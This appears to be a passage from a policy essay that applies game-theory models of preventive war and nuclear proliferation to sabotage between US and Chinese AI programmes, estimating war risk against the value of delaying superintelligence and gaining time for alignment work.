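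Sabotage that kept the rival's chance of success below this threshold could therefore prevent a war. Bas and Coe leave limited attacks out of their model for simplicity. They say in a footnote that such an attack would presumably be less destructive than a war but might have to be repeated.

They also consider the period before either state has the technology, which is where the United States and China are with superintelligence. War is more likely in that period if both states expect the technology to favour one side. This suggests that one-sided sabotage could raise the risk of war. Neither government has much reason to expect defeat if their AI projects are close, but repeated attacks on one project would give its government a reason.

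In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Debs and Monteiro let states choose whether to pursue the technology, a choice that Bas and Coe's 2012 model leaves out. They find that the outcome depends on detection. If a rival can see the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the investment and peace prevails. If the investment can stay hidden, a state may be tempted to present its new strength as a fait accompli, and its rival may attack without conclusive evidence. AI research is closer to the hidden case, and sabotage would probably make it even more hidden.

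*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), also by Bas and Coe, models a state that chooses to develop nuclear weapons in two stages. A rival cannot see its progress clearly and waits to attack until a bomb seems imminent. If the rival goes too long without reassuring intelligence, it may attack a programme that is still in the first stage, which Bas and Coe call a mistaken war. The more the bomb would shift the balance of power, the less patient the rival is and the more likely mistaken wars become.

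Delaying a programme can help it succeed. Bas and Coe show in their online appendix that making a programme slightly harder lowers its chance of producing a bomb. But if it becomes much harder, the watching state usually relaxes and waits longer, which can give the programme a better chance overall. Better monitoring reduces mistaken wars, but where monitoring was poor, it can also improve the programme's chances because the watching state more often learns that it can safely wait. This is a stronger objection to a single raid than to continuous sabotage, since a state that keeps attacking has not relaxed.

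The historical evidence fits the idea that states wait. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, Bas and Coe found preventive attacks in only about 6 percent of cases when intelligence put a bomb less than four years away, and in 1.9 percent when it seemed further off. *Peaceful Uncertainty* argues that models of shifting power generally predict too much war, because many assume that states know how power will shift when they have to estimate it.

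Other political scientists study low-level attacks directly and call them "hassling". *Hassling as Money Burning* argues that such attacks can avert a preventive war. If the damaging skirmishes might continue even after a big war, winning the war is worth less, so the declining state has less reason to start one. But Schram's *When Deterrence Fails* (2020) finds that getting better at hassling can leave a state worse off because of how its rising rival responds. In this model, the rising state doesn't know how well the other state can hassle it, so it doesn't know how fast it can grow without provoking hassling or war. The same uncertainty would be common in AI, because states keep their best cyberweapons secret.

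### Sabotage that the target expects

The delay model assumes that operations lose force because the target repairs or protects its equipment. *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions* (Vićić, Davis and Mehta, 2025) describes another way they can lose force. In its model, hidden sabotage only makes a government's project look less promising than it is, without physically damaging it, so the government is more likely to give it up when threatened with sanctions. Stuxnet partly worked like this, since Iranian officials blamed and fired their own scientists for the broken centrifuges.

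A government that suspects sabotage gives less weight to its own bad results. Suppose sanctions would make it abandon any project with less than a 30 percent chance of success, and sabotage makes that chance look half as large. If the government thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its rival can sabotage it, a hidden attack makes it abandon projects with up to a 40 percent chance of success. If it is 90 percent sure that the rival can, it abandons only those with up to about a 32 percent chance, so the attack achieves almost nothing.

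But the saboteur can't easily stop. If it did, the suspicious government would go on discounting its bad results and persist with any project that had more than about a 16 percent chance. Vićić and colleagues conclude that the saboteur may be worse off than if it had never had the weapon, yet still have to keep using it. Their result covers only the effect on the target's confidence, and sabotage that also destroys work would still cause some delay. Even so, a standing sabotage regime has a reason to continue after it has stopped being useful.

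### What is a delay worth in AI?

Delaney points out that developing superintelligence a week before China would not automatically give the United States supremacy, because supremacy depends on the gap in capabilities. A delay can benefit a saboteur by changing that gap, or benefit everyone by allowing more time to make AI safe.

Wildeford and Delaney estimate that China is about six months behind, so it would have to delay American developers by six months to draw level. That would take three operations that each destroyed two months of work, with a combined 6 percent risk of war at the model's 2 percent per operation. If each operation destroyed only half a month of work, China would need 12 of them, and the risk would rise to 22 percent. A six-month delay might be decisive during an intelligence recursion but matter little otherwise.

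The value of sabotage also depends on how soon advanced AI would otherwise arrive. At a fixed rate of attack, the delay is proportional to the work remaining. One operation every four months, each destroying two months of work, adds two years to a project that needs two years, but only six months to one that needs six months. Adding two years to the shorter project would still take 12 operations, but over 30 months instead of 48, so tensions would have less time to ease between them. AI systems that do much of the research may also redo lost work faster, although they can't quickly replace destroyed chips.

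Delaney suggests judging a joint slowdown partly by how much the extra time improves the chance of solving alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. Suppose a two-year delay raised that chance from 50 to 60 percent but also created a 22 percent risk of war. Considering only these two dangers, the delay would be worthwhile if failing at alignment were more than about twice as bad as the war. If the risk of war were 62 percent, failure would have to be more than about six times as bad. Someone who expects misaligned AI to cause human extinction might accept either risk, but only if the extra time improved the chance of solving alignment.

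Delay may not help much. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, describe a common argument for it. Alignment researchers need advanced systems to study, and may need them as assistants, so slowing AI would also slow their work. Sabotage is especially likely to do this, because an attack on a laboratory may also destroy its safety experiments, and staff repairing the damage cannot do research. Safety work could continue during an agreed pause.

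### When both sides sabotage

Suppose the leading developer needs 24 months and its rival needs 30, and each side sabotages the other every four months, destroying two months of work each time. Both then work at half speed and finish after 48 and 60 months. The leader still wins, and its lead grows from 6 months to 12. By the time it finishes, the two sides have carried out a total of 24 operations, which together carry a 38 percent risk of war. A third developer that needed 36 months and wasn't sabotaged would finish before both of them, so they would have a reason to sabotage it as well.

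Each side might continue the sabotage anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how supporters of an AI race see the choice, using made-up scores. A state gets 4 points if it races alone and 0 if only its rival races. Each gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. Racing scores higher whatever the rival does, so both race and get 2 points instead of 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this view because they think it leaves out much of the danger of racing, including preventive war. Mutual sabotage could be a similar trap, since neither government would want to stop alone.

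An agreement to slow down could produce the same 24-month delay without any sabotage. Delaney thinks such an agreement would need good verification, because a state that doubts its rival's compliance is under pressure to break the agreement first. Years of hidden sabotage would make those doubts worse, since either side could mistake an ordinary technical failure for a violation.

Conflict might still help bring about an agreement. In separate work on nuclear programmes, Bas and Coe find that states can make a deal only if damaging conflict would occur without one. Deals are most likely when a programme is rudimentary or seems close to success. Late deals are more generous, so a state that expects one will refuse an early offer and keep working. A government with a promising AI project might hold out in the same way until the project was nearly finished, when its rival would also have the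 strongest reason to attack.
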